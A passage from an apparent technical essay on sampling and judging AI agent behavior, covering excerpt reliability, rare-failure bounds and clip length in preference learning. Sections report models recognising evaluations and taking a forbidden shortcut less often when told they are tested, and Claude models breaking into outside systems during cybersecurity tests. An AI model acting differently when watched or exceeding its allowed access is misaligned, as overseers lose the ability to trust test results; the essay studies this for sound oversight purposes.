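More excerpts from one run can't reduce the 3 units that belong to the run, so they can't raise reliability above .5, and neither can a single long excerpt. More judges reduce only the 2 units of judging error, so even a thousand people watching one excerpt would reach a reliability of less than .38.

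Extra judges help when judging error is the main problem. To check whether it is, the overseer can have two people rate the same excerpts. If they disagree, more judges or better training will improve the ratings. If they agree about each excerpt but an agent's excerpts get very different scores, the overseer needs to see more behavior. Dividing the excerpts among several judges is still sensible, because the table assumes that a judge's errors are independent from one excerpt to the next, and one person's dislike of an agent's style would not average out.

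When excerpts are short and scattered, the overseer has to work out what the agent is doing each time. The excerpts also have to be representative. Murphy and Hall report that slices from the middle of a conversation generally represented the whole better than slices from either end. For a coding agent, taking only the middle would leave out the planning and the final report, so it is safer to divide each run into phases and draw excerpts at random from each. Excerpts chosen because they looked important will bias these estimates.

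### Comparing two robot policies

Roboticists face a similar problem when they test whether a new policy, the rule by which a robot chooses its actions, is better than the old one. They usually run whole trials and record only success or failure. Snyder and colleagues say that 10 to 60 trials is typical, since a person has to reset the scene after each one and large policies run slowly.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials of each policy. This matches the standard calculation for a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real difference. The number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap takes about four times as many.

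A fixed number of trials also wastes effort when one policy is obviously better. But an evaluator who checks an ordinary statistical test after every trial, and stops at the first result in favor of the new policy, will declare too many false winners. Snyder and colleagues designed the STEP test to allow repeated checking. The evaluator first sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false winner, say 5%. Both policies then attempt the task once per round, and after each round the evaluator looks up the two success counts in a table computed beforehand. Depending on the entry, the evaluator declares the new policy better, declares it no better, or continues. STEP spreads the 5% risk evenly over all the permitted rounds, so the total stays within the limit.

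In one experiment, a robot folded a towel using two versions of a policy, one trained for longer than the other. Over 50 trials each, the two versions succeeded 56% and 92% of the time. STEP needed only 19 to 23 trials of each version to settle the comparison, depending on the maximum number of trials the evaluator had set. Two closer comparisons, in which a robot put a carrot on a plate, remained undecided after 100 trials on each side. The success rates were 59% against 68% in one and 68% against 76% in the other. Snyder and colleagues calculate that if those were the true rates, the evaluator would need to set a maximum of about 500 trials.

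STEP assumes the trials are independent draws from the conditions of interest. The towel experiment used five starting arrangements, ten times each, so it is good evidence that the longer-trained version does better on those five but weaker evidence about towels in other positions.

Recording more detail from each trial can reduce the number of trials needed. Under a pass/fail rule, a robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both count as failures. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) instead gave partial credit for completed subtasks. Across five comparisons on real robots, its method settled four comparisons in 286 trials. STEP, which could use only success or failure, settled two in 376 trials, and the fixed design would have taken 500. The reduction depends on someone watching each trial closely enough to record which subtasks the robot finished.

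### Ruling out a rare failure

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file in a fraction p of excerpts, and the overseer recognizes every deletion. A random excerpt is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent excerpts are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

$$n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

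because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three: n excerpts without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. That isn't the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what the overseer had reason to believe beforehand.

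Small samples are weak evidence of reliability. By this rule, a robot that succeeds in all 20 trials could still fail about 15% of the time. *Physical AI* gives a slightly more cautious figure, a success rate of at least 83.2%, which corresponds to an interval that allows for error in both directions.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 excerpts with no failures. If the judge notices only half the failures, the number doubles to about 6,000. The overseer can estimate how many failures a judge misses by planting known ones among the excerpts. If the judge finds one failure in n excerpts, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the overseer would need about 4,700 excerpts in total, with no second failure, to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

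Judging 3,000 clips takes 3 hours and 20 minutes at four seconds each, roughly the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors. At five minutes each, a plausible pace for transcript excerpts, it takes 250 hours. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 excerpts may still not be reassuring, because if failures occur independently, about 18% of 200-excerpt runs would contain at least one.

Some failures are so rare that someone reading transcripts at random is unlikely to find them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. Someone reading 3,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 6% chance of finding at least one.

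Anthropic later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its search had missed. The rule of three doesn't account for such gaps, since it applies only to the pool from which the excerpts come. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, scanned them for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is some evidence that the search works, but a method that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time.

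### Excerpts from the same run

The rule of three assumes that excerpts are independent, but excerpts from the same run aren't. Suppose an agent deletes files only when the disk is full, and the disk is full in 1 run out of 20. If the overseer takes 100 excerpts from each of 30 runs, there is a 21% chance that none of those runs included a full disk. In that case all 3,000 excerpts would be clean, even though the agent fails in 5% of its runs.

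For a failure of this kind, the overseer should count runs. Thirty runs without a failure put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, however thoroughly the overseer reads them. *Physical AI* also warns that robot trials can be correlated because they share a setup. Similarly, 30 attempts at one programming task can miss a failure that only a different task would trigger.

### Failures that no short clip contains

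Some failures consist of two steps that are harmless separately. For example, a coding agent might copy a password into a settings file at step 40 of a 500-step run, then publish the whole folder at step 400. Programs often keep passwords in settings files, and publishing the folder may be part of the task. A 20-step excerpt can't include both steps, so a judge who sees such excerpts one at a time will notice none of these failures. The rule of three then gives no bound on how often they happen, however many excerpts the judge sees.

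Showing the judge two random 20-step excerpts from the same run hardly helps. The chance that one contains the copying and the other contains the publishing is about 0.3%, and the judge would still have to connect them. Even a randomly placed continuous excerpt of 400 steps would include both only about 40% of the time. To catch such failures, the overseer needs the whole run or a way to search it for related steps.

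### When the agent suspects a test

Sampling only shows how an agent behaves under the conditions in which the excerpts were recorded. If the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, adding more test runs gives a more precise estimate of its behavior in tests, but that estimate may be wrong for ordinary use. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness."

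In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Anthropic said in November 2026 that the model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

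A model can consider that it is in a test and carry on as usual, so the 96% doesn't measure how much its behavior changed. Anthropic came closer to measuring this by examining the model's internal states during its audits. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, the evidence linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change. An overseer needs that estimate to correct the test results.

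*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models were given a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs with that statement and 34% without it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 53% and 57%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds up, an overseer who sampled only runs with the benchmark statement would underestimate how often Fable 5.2 takes the shortcut without it by a factor of almost five.

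An agent that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave better. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, and a model that believes nothing around it is real may be less careful.

The overseer also can't simply discard the runs in which an agent mentions being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites AI Security Institute results showing that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Excerpts from ordinary use avoid much of the problem, but the overseer can collect them only after the agent is at work.

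## What learning theory says about segment length

The sampling arithmetic assumes that the agent stays the same while the overseer judges it. But in training, the labels change the agent, and until it has finished learning, it earns less reward than the best possible behavior would. Learning theorists call the total shortfall regret. If the best behavior earns 20 points per attempt and an agent earns 15, 17 and 19 in its first three attempts, its regret is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9.

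### Thumbs up or a total score

Du and colleagues asked how regret depends on segment length. In their model, the agent makes K attempts, called episodes, of H steps each. Each combination of situation and action has its own reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, which the agent must infer from the overseer's labels. The overseer labels m equal segments in each episode, where m ranges from 1 (the whole episode) to H (single steps).

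She can label segments in two ways. Under binary feedback, she gives each segment a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The probability of a thumbs up follows the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, with the segment's total reward in place of the difference in reward between two clips. A segment with a total reward of 0 gets a thumbs up half the time, and one with a total of 2 gets a thumbs up 88% of the time. Under sum feedback, she reports the total itself, plus a little random noise from each step.

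Segment length matters enormously for the first kind of label and hardly at all for the second. For binary feedback, Du and colleagues designed an algorithm and proved an upper limit on its regret that contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right).$$

Halving the number of segments squares this factor. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid the factor on the hardest problems, except for an arbitrarily small reduction in its exponent. For sum feedback, the best achievable regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{HK}$, and m appears only inside a logarithm.

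Simulations with 100-step episodes agreed with the theorems. As m rose from 1 to 100, regret fell rapidly under binary feedback but only slightly under sum feedback. The sum result is more surprising because m = 100 provides a hundred times as many labels per episode as m = 1.

These limits grow with the number of situations the agent can meet, which makes them useless for a robot with a camera. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each situation and action by a fixed list of d features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Regret then grows with d rather than with the number of situations, and both findings about m still hold.

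### Why long segments waste a thumbs up

Suppose one agent earns 0.20 at every step of a 100-step episode and another earns 0.19. The table shows how often each would get a thumbs up and how many labels per agent an overseer would need to tell them apart. The last column uses the same calculation as for the robots' success rates, with the same 5% and 20% error risks.

| Steps per segment | Better agent gets thumbs up | Worse agent gets thumbs up | Labels needed per agent |
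|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 54.7% | 630,000 |
| 10 | 88.1% | 87.0% | 14,000 |
| 20 | 98.2% | 97.8% | 20,000 |
| 100 | all but 1 in 490 million | all but 1 in 180 million | 5 billion |

The two agents' whole episodes are worth 20 and 19 points, where the logistic curve is almost flat, so both agents get a thumbs up almost every time. A single step is worth so little that the chance of a thumbs up is close to 50/50.

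Du and colleagues trace the exponential factor to this flatness. The slope of the curve at a total of $x$ is $1/(e^{x}+e^{-x}+2)$, and the regret depends on the square root of the slope's reciprocal. For the largest possible segment total, $x = Hr_{\max}/m$, that square root is roughly $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$.

The proof that the factor is unavoidable uses a problem much like the example. One opening action leads to a place where every step earns the maximum, the others lead to a place where every step earns slightly less, and the overseer approves of both. The proof applies only to very long training, starting at about a billion episodes with $Hr_{\max}=20$, one label per episode and 45 combinations of situation and action. No agent can lose more than $2Hr_{\max}$ in an episode, so in practice the exponential factor means that the agent takes an extremely long time to learn.

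The example also depends on the overseer using a fixed standard for what deserves a thumbs up. If she instead compares whole episodes from the two agents, only the one-point difference between 20 and 19 matters. She then prefers the better agent 73% of the time, and about 34 comparisons are enough to show that it is better. If she compares single steps, the difference is 0.01 and she needs over 300,000 comparisons. Longer clips can therefore be far more informative when comparing similar agents.

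Comparisons give little information when one side is much better. If the totals differ by 10, the better clip wins 99.995% of the time, whether or not it could be improved. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, found this problem in many methods that train language models on preferences. These methods compare the current model's answers with those of a fixed, weaker reference model, and the number of comparisons that theory guaranteed to be enough grew exponentially with the range of rewards. Chen and colleagues' algorithm regularly replaces the reference with a newer version of the model. This keeps the comparisons close, so the number guaranteed to be enough grows only as a fixed power of the range. They studied whole answers, but the same reasoning favors pairing long clips from agents of similar ability.

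### Spending a fixed number of labels

In the theorems, an overseer who divides episodes into shorter segments also gives more labels. The leading terms of the results from Du and colleagues and Liu and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how she should use a fixed number of labels, though neither group addresses that question.

Under binary feedback, regret over K episodes grows as $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)\sqrt{mK}$. A supply of N labels covers K = N/m episodes. Dividing the regret by K gives an average loss per episode proportional to

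$$\frac{m\,\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The table evaluates this for 100-step episodes with $r_{\max}=0.2$, so $Hr_{\max}=20$. The fourth column instead fixes the number of episodes, so the overseer watches the same amount of footage however she divides it. The figures are relative and can be compared only within a column.

| Segments per episode (m) | Steps per segment | Thumbs up: loss for the same number of labels | Thumbs up: loss for the same footage | Total score: loss for the same number of labels |
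|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 22,000 | 22,000 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 37 | 17 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 27 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 33 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 110 | 11 | 10 |

For a fixed number of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, ten segments are best, and judging single steps is about four times worse. The optimal number of segments is $m = Hr_{\max}/2$, so each segment is $2/r_{\max}$ steps long. This length doesn't depend on H, so ten-step segments are also best for a 1,000-step episode. At that length, the best possible segment would get a thumbs up 88% of the time. Using the exact slope of the curve lowers the optimum from ten segments to about eight.

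When the overseer gives each segment a total score, she should judge whole episodes if she can provide only a limited number of labels. How she divides the footage into segments makes no difference if the amount of footage is the limit.

The calculation describes what an ideal learner could extract from the labels, and a real algorithm may do better with shorter segments. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, $Hr_{\max}$ was only 2.4. For a fixed number of episodes, the leading terms imply that loss would be lowest with two or three segments and roughly twice as high with 24. Yet they report that regret fell substantially as m increased. A likely reason is that their algorithm explores by adding random noise to its estimates, and this noise, which is sized for the worst case, shrinks steeply as segments get shorter.

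### Learning from totals alone

A learner can do as well with one total per episode as with a score for every step. It knows which actions it took in each episode, so it can fit rewards for individual actions that add up to the totals. A shopper could work out the price of each item in the same way from receipts that list the goods but show only a total price, though it would take many receipts with different mixtures of goods.

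Dividing an episode into more segments gives the learner more reward totals, but each total covers fewer actions. Du and colleagues show that these two effects cancel when the aim is to predict the total reward for a whole episode, and the agent needs only that prediction to choose between ways of behaving. But predicting episode totals accurately doesn't guarantee correct credit assignment. If an agent always opens a file just before editing it, the totals show only the combined value of the two actions, so the agent can behave well without anybody knowing which of the two mattered.

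Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach a similar conclusion for learning from recorded trajectories. They fit step rewards to the totals by least squares and prove that this is no harder than learning from step-by-step scores, up to polynomial factors in the episode length H. Those factors can still be large. The error in their guarantee grows as $H^{1.5}$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, so episodes ten times as long could require a thousand times as many trajectories for the same error.

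Their result also requires the recordings to cover every situation and action that the new behavior would involve, though not every sequence of them. For example, a task with two possible actions at each of 100 steps, where the situation depends only on the step number, has $2^{100}$ possible trajectories. Recordings of random actions will almost certainly never contain the best trajectory, but each of the 200 combinations of step and action will appear in about half of them, which meets the requirement.

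In other settings, learning from totals is much harder. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* considers a learner that sees only the total, not the trajectory. Liu and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that regret can then grow exponentially with episode length. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that outcome-only feedback can be exponentially worse than step-by-step feedback even for learners that see their trajectories, if they have to explore for themselves and generalize across many situations.

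People also can't usually report a total on the scale the learner needs. A game score or the number of passing tests is closer to sum feedback than a human opinion is. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) offers a compromise in which the overseer rates each episode on a scale with several levels. This distinguishes more degrees of quality than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the scale also has a maximum, and two excellent long episodes may both receive it.

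### When later steps hide an early mistake

When a run is scored by a pass or fail at the end rather than by a sum of step rewards, an early mistake can have little effect on the score. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, models a process in which each step passes a state to the next, such as a half-finished proof that is either sound or flawed. Later steps may repair a flaw or spoil sound work, so the more steps follow, the less the final result depends on the early ones.

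Suppose a fraction η of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step survives each later step. To judge a step that lies k steps before the end, with a total error probability of at most ε, the overseer needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{k}\,\Delta^2}$$

runs labeled pass or fail. Here Δ² measures how differently a good and a bad step leave the state immediately afterward. With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million labeled runs reach back about 110 steps. With η = 0.7 they reach back only 32. An overseer with a thousand runs, a more realistic number for human labels, could judge only the last 44 steps even at η = 0.9.

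Restarting the agent many times from the same point is of limited help because the continuations tend to fail in similar ways. If their results correlate at 0.2, 500 continuations provide about as much information as five independent ones.

This appears to contradict Jia and colleagues, but Emadi points out that their guarantee depends on coverage, and that in his setting the data needed for coverage grows exponentially with length. The two results also concern different judgments, since Jia and colleagues want an agent that behaves well on average, while Emadi wants to know whether a particular step was good, which is closer to diagnosing a failure.

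Emadi proposes checking the work partway through, so that each step only needs to have a detectable effect at the next check. A 500-step run with η = 0.9 needs at least four intermediate checks if a million runs are available, and at least 11 if a thousand are. These numbers depend heavily on η, which nobody knows in advance for a coding agent. Emadi suggests estimating it by sampling continuations from different starting points and measuring how much they overlap.

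### Where to make the cuts

If every step obscures the past equally, evenly spaced checks are best because they minimize the longest stretch without one. Emadi proves that if some steps obscure it more, the overseer can use the fewest checks by placing each as late as her supply of labels allows. The checks are then closest together where information is lost fastest.

Liu and colleagues considered a different reason for uneven cuts, which is to fit them to the agent's behavior. After each episode, their algorithm uses what the agent did to choose how many segments to make and where to divide them. It could, for instance, separate familiar behavior from new behavior. The overseer then gives each segment a thumbs up or down. However, the agent's behavior within a segment affects their regret bound only logarithmically, so tailoring the cuts to it brings no substantial gain.

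The length of the segments matters much more, since a segment of ℓ steps contributes a term of about $\exp(\ell r_{\max})$. With $r_{\max}=0.2$, dividing 100 steps into four segments of 25 gives a sum of about 590. Dividing them into one segment of 40 and three of 20 gives about 3,100. Regret grows with the square root of the sum, so it is 2.3 times as high with the unequal segments. Equal division also did best in simulations with four and six segments. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could benefit from unequal segments.

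Their overseer finds every segment equally easy to judge, even if a cut falls mid-maneuver. Du and colleagues argue that segments are convenient for people partly because each can contain one recognizable piece of driving, such as parking or crossing an intersection. Segments of equal length would often split these pieces, and a mathematical bound that leaves out human understanding can't show how much harder that makes them to judge.

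### Judging a segment by where it leads

So far the overseer has judged only what happened inside the segment. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) assume that people also consider what will probably happen next. If two robots average the same distance from a goal over a segment, but one is approaching it and the other is moving away, most people would prefer the first.

In their model, the overseer compares two segments of L steps each. For each segment, she adds the rewards from the steps before the last to her guess of everything the agent will earn from the last step onward. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, so with γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps ahead counts about half. The probability that she prefers the first segment is the logistic function of the first total minus the second. She has to predict only how the current agent will carry on, whereas the regret preference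 model requires her to know how the best possible agent would behave.

The SP3O algorithm trains an agent on these comparisons without a reward model. It collects many votes on each pair of segments, converts the share of votes into an estimated difference in value, and makes the actions in the better segment more likely.

If the overseer views N steps in total, longer segments mean fewer of them. Assmus and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating the agent's value is at most

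$$\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}.$$

The first term is sampling error, which grows with L because the same N steps yield fewer segments to average over. The second term comes from the overseer's guess, which may be wrong by up to ν. The guess covers what happens after the segment ends, so with a longer segment it is discounted more and adds less error.

With γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ν = 5, the agent's value can be at most 20, so the guess may be off by a quarter of the full range. For N = 10,000 viewed steps, the bound is lowest when segments are about 43 steps long, where the error is at most 3.1. The bound is 4.9 at five steps and 3.9 at 100. For N = 100,000, the best length rises to about 71 steps. An overseer with more time should therefore watch longer segments as well as more of them.

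Segments can be shorter when the human is good at predicting what happens next. If the human's guess is never wrong by more than 1, the best segment length for 10,000 viewed steps falls from 43 steps to one. According to this bound, an expert who can see at once where a move leads gains nothing from watching the rest, while a novice needs to see it happen.

Assmus and colleagues tested the trade-off on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with episodes of 1,000 steps. They tried segment lengths from 5 to 40 steps at six viewing budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged the results of 4,000 training runs for each setting. The best length rose steadily with the budget, as the bound predicts.

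The judge in this test was a program that was given the true rewards, including those the agent went on to collect after the segment, so it didn't have to predict them. Its error came from chance variation in that one continuation, whereas a person might consistently misjudge what a certain posture leads to. The test supports the direction of the trade-off, but the best segment lengths for human judges could be very different.

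It also simulated 50 votes for each pair, which required far more labels than people could supply. Even with the smallest budget and the longest segments, one training run used about 350,000 votes, while Christiano and colleagues' contractors made at most several thousand comparisons per task.

In further tests on three simulated robots, Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three methods that judge whole trajectories. The judge saw as many steps with Online DPO and P3O as with SP3O, and a little over half as many with ZPG. At the longest episode length, SP3O did best on all three robots with at least one of the segment lengths 5, 20 and 50. Having three chances to do best gave SP3O somewhat of an advantage. Assmus and colleagues also trained a language model to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the judge. Judging separate sentences became more efficient relative to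 judging whole passages as the passages got longer. Toxicity is a favorable case, because a sentence is usually toxic or harmless by itself. It would be harder to judge an argument sentence by sentence if its flaw were a conflict between the second sentence and the ninth.

### Time, tiredness and errors that change with length

None of these models measures the human time each label takes. Du and colleagues count episodes, and Assmus and colleagues count viewed steps, as if an overseer could move from one pair of clips to the next without pausing. Viewing times measured in training experiments include time to get oriented and decide. Any fixed amount of time per label favors longer segments. If getting oriented and deciding take as long as watching 100 steps per comparison, the L in the first term of the SP3O bound becomes L + 50, and the best length for a total of 10,000 steps rises from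 43 to about 52.

The models' overseers also never tire, so their labels stay equally careful throughout. Careless answers do the most damage where good and bad behavior get nearly the same response. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, telling apart the two agents that earn 0.20 and 0.19 per step takes about 22,000 labels on ten-step segments, up from 14,000. For thumbs on whole episodes, the number rises from 5 billion to about 70 million billion. An overseer who gives thumbs and gets tired after an hour would therefore do better with short segments, even though the fixed overhead of each label favors longer ones.

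The assumption that matters most is that an overseer becomes more certain as the total reward in a segment grows. A person might instead respond to average quality, and call a long clip good only if it was good throughout. The flat part of the curve would then stop being a problem, because a 100-step clip with a reward of 0.20 per step would get a thumbs up 55% of the time, the same as a single step. Assmus and colleagues programmed their simulated judge this way for the methods that compare whole trajectories, so that the same difference in average reward gave the same preference at every episode length. People may also forget the start of a long clip or misread a short one, which would make their error change with length. None of the bounds accounts for that, so an overseer can't use them to choose a length in seconds without measurements of how people actually judge.

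## Training experiments that varied clip length

A 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues established the use of one-to-two-second clips and provided much of what researchers know about clip length and human judgment. The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for robot tasks and 1.7 seconds for Atari video games. People supplied 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so a task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

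Some earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time, so each one took less than a tenth as long. With 700 labels on these clips, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length based on how long raters took to answer. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening, so a little more footage added almost no time. With longer clips, response time rose roughly in proportion to clip length. They tried to pick the shortest length at which this proportional rise had begun.

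"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that longer clips help more per clip but less per frame. This is the most direct evidence available on clip length with human raters, but the paper describes it only in words, without rating times or error rates for each length.

They tested an extreme case by replacing the clips with single frames. On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 single-frame comparisons learned much less than agents trained on 700 clip comparisons. The labels came from a simulated judge that always picked the option with more true reward, so a short clip couldn't confuse it. The agents must therefore have learned less because each label covered so little behavior. Human raters would have had the added difficulty of making sense of a still image.

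In the game Qbert, agents trained on a simulated judge's labels eventually played nearly as well as agents trained on the real score, but the agent trained on people's labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert can be confusing and hard to evaluate. This could plausibly explain the gap, but they didn't test it by lengthening the clips, and they had only one training run with human labels. They also mention other problems with the human labels for the games, such as contractors who judged inconsistently or worked at uneven rates.

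In the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's score. An agent that moves at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely earns points to learn from. Human raters tended to reward any progress toward passing, even if the agent never passed a car. A person can see what a short clip is leading to, but a simulated judge that only adds up points can't. Simulated judges can therefore make short clips look either better or worse than they would be with people.

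### What an hour of judging buys

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how orientation time affects the choice of clip length. If a person spends two seconds getting oriented and watches two L-second clips one after the other, each comparison takes 2 + 2L seconds.

| Length of each clip | Time per comparison | Comparisons per hour | Behavior seen per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3 s | 1,200 | 20 min |
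| 1.5 s | 5 s | 720 | 36 min |
| 5 s | 12 s | 300 | 50 min |
| 10 s | 22 s | 164 | 55 min |
| 30 s | 62 s | 58 | 58 min |

Lengthening clips from half a second to 1.5 seconds reduces the number of labels the overseer can give in an hour by 40%, but she sees 80% more behavior. Lengthening them from 1.5 seconds to ten reduces the number of labels by a further 77%, and she sees only about 50% more behavior. Beyond ten seconds, orientation takes up so little of the hour that longer clips can add almost no footage.

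The model probably slightly overestimates how long raters take to compare short clips. When Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper to do backflips, they made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, which is under four seconds each. Raters may watch both clips at once, which would cut the time to 3.5 seconds for 1.5-second clips and 12 seconds for ten-second clips. The model also has no threshold like the one they describe. If every comparison took at least four seconds, quarter-second clips would take as long to compare as one-second clips, and there would be no reason to use the shorter ones.

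To choose a length, the overseer also needs to know how much more a longer clip teaches. In the table, a label on a ten-second clip has to be worth 4.4 labels on 1.5-second clips to justify its cost. Christiano and colleagues' observation that longer clips help more per clip but less per frame fits a curve in which the value of a label grows as $L^a$, with a between 0 and 1. If orientation takes $t_0$ seconds, the value gained per hour is highest at

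$$L = \frac{t_0}{2}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

With two seconds of orientation, the best clip length is 1 second for a = 0.5, 1.5 seconds for a = 0.6 and 4 seconds for a = 0.8. The best length is sensitive to a, which nobody seems to have measured. It is also proportional to the orientation time, so if an overseer needs 30 seconds to work out what an agent is doing, the best length for a = 0.6 rises from 1.5 seconds to 22.5 seconds.

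The answer is very different for an overseer comparing two similar agents under the Bradley-Terry model, where a would be about 2 and longer clips would keep helping. Christiano and colleagues' raters evidently weren't in that situation. Their clips came from an agent that was still learning, and the reward model had to learn which kinds of moment were good. Many different moments are more useful for that than one long stretch.

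Collecting several labels from each viewing also spreads out the time people spend getting oriented. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people watched two robot recordings side by side and said which was better on each of several criteria. Each label took less time on average than when people gave only one per pair, as we would expect if much of the time goes to watching and understanding the recordings. But the extra labels cover different aspects of the same behavior, so they don't replace seeing more of it.

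Both money and time limit how many labels researchers can collect. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents each, compared with about $25 for the computing in one Atari run. At 22 seconds per comparison, 5,000 labels would take about 31 hours.

### Longer segments with a simulated judge

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) varied segment length more systematically. The researchers used 30 small grid worlds in which an agent moves from cell to cell, collecting rewards and penalties on the way to a destination. Each segment consisted of 1 to 20 random moves from a random starting cell. For each length, the researchers created sets of 3 to 3,000 comparisons, fitted a reward function to each set, and checked whether an agent that maximized this function would do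 nearly as well as possible.

Simulated judges produced all the labels in this test. One kind chose between segments by their total reward. The other followed the regret preference model, which scores a segment by how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones. Each kind had a version that always chose the better segment and another that chose it only with some probability.

For each number of comparisons, Knox and colleagues ranked the segment lengths by how often they led to near-optimal behavior. They computed a rank correlation (Kendall's tau), which is 1 if longer segments always did better and 0 if length made no difference.

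| Basis of the simulated judge's choice | Errors | Average correlation of length with success | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | None | .80 | .016 |
| Total reward | Some | .51 | .016 |
| Regret preference model | None | .25 | .219 |
| Regret preference model | Some | .47 | .016 |

Longer segments did better in three of the four conditions. A p-value of .016 is the lowest this test can produce with seven dataset sizes, and it requires a positive correlation at every size. The benefit was large only for the judge that compared total reward without error. Knox and colleagues call the effect minor for the error-prone judge that used the regret preference model, and they found no significant trend for the error-free judge that used the same model.

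The result agrees with Christiano and colleagues' finding that longer clips are more helpful per clip. It doesn't show that longer clips are worth the extra viewing time, because the researchers held the number of labels fixed. The 20-step segments contained 20 times as much behavior as the same number of single steps, but the simulated judge needed no extra time to review them. Human judges with a fixed number of hours would have labeled fewer of the longer segments, so each label would have had to be more useful to compensate.

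Knox and colleagues suspect that longer segments make credit assignment harder but also cover more combinations of events. The wider coverage seems to have outweighed the added difficulty in their grids, which were at most 15 cells wide and 10 high. Assmus and colleagues found that segments could be either too short or too long on a robot task where the simulated judge saw a fixed total number of steps.

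Knox and colleagues also collected preferences from people, but they varied segment length only with simulated judges. The experiment therefore can't show whether a one-step segment would confuse a person or whether a person could keep track of 20 moves.

### How much of Hopper a person needs to see

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, used clips with many more steps than those of Christiano and colleagues. They asked eight people to rate clips of simulated robots, one at a time. For Hopper, they judged 50 steps too short to assess the behavior adequately. They capped the clips at 200 steps because substantially longer ones tend to be harder for reward-learning methods to use. They present this as a design choice and give no accuracy figures for either length.

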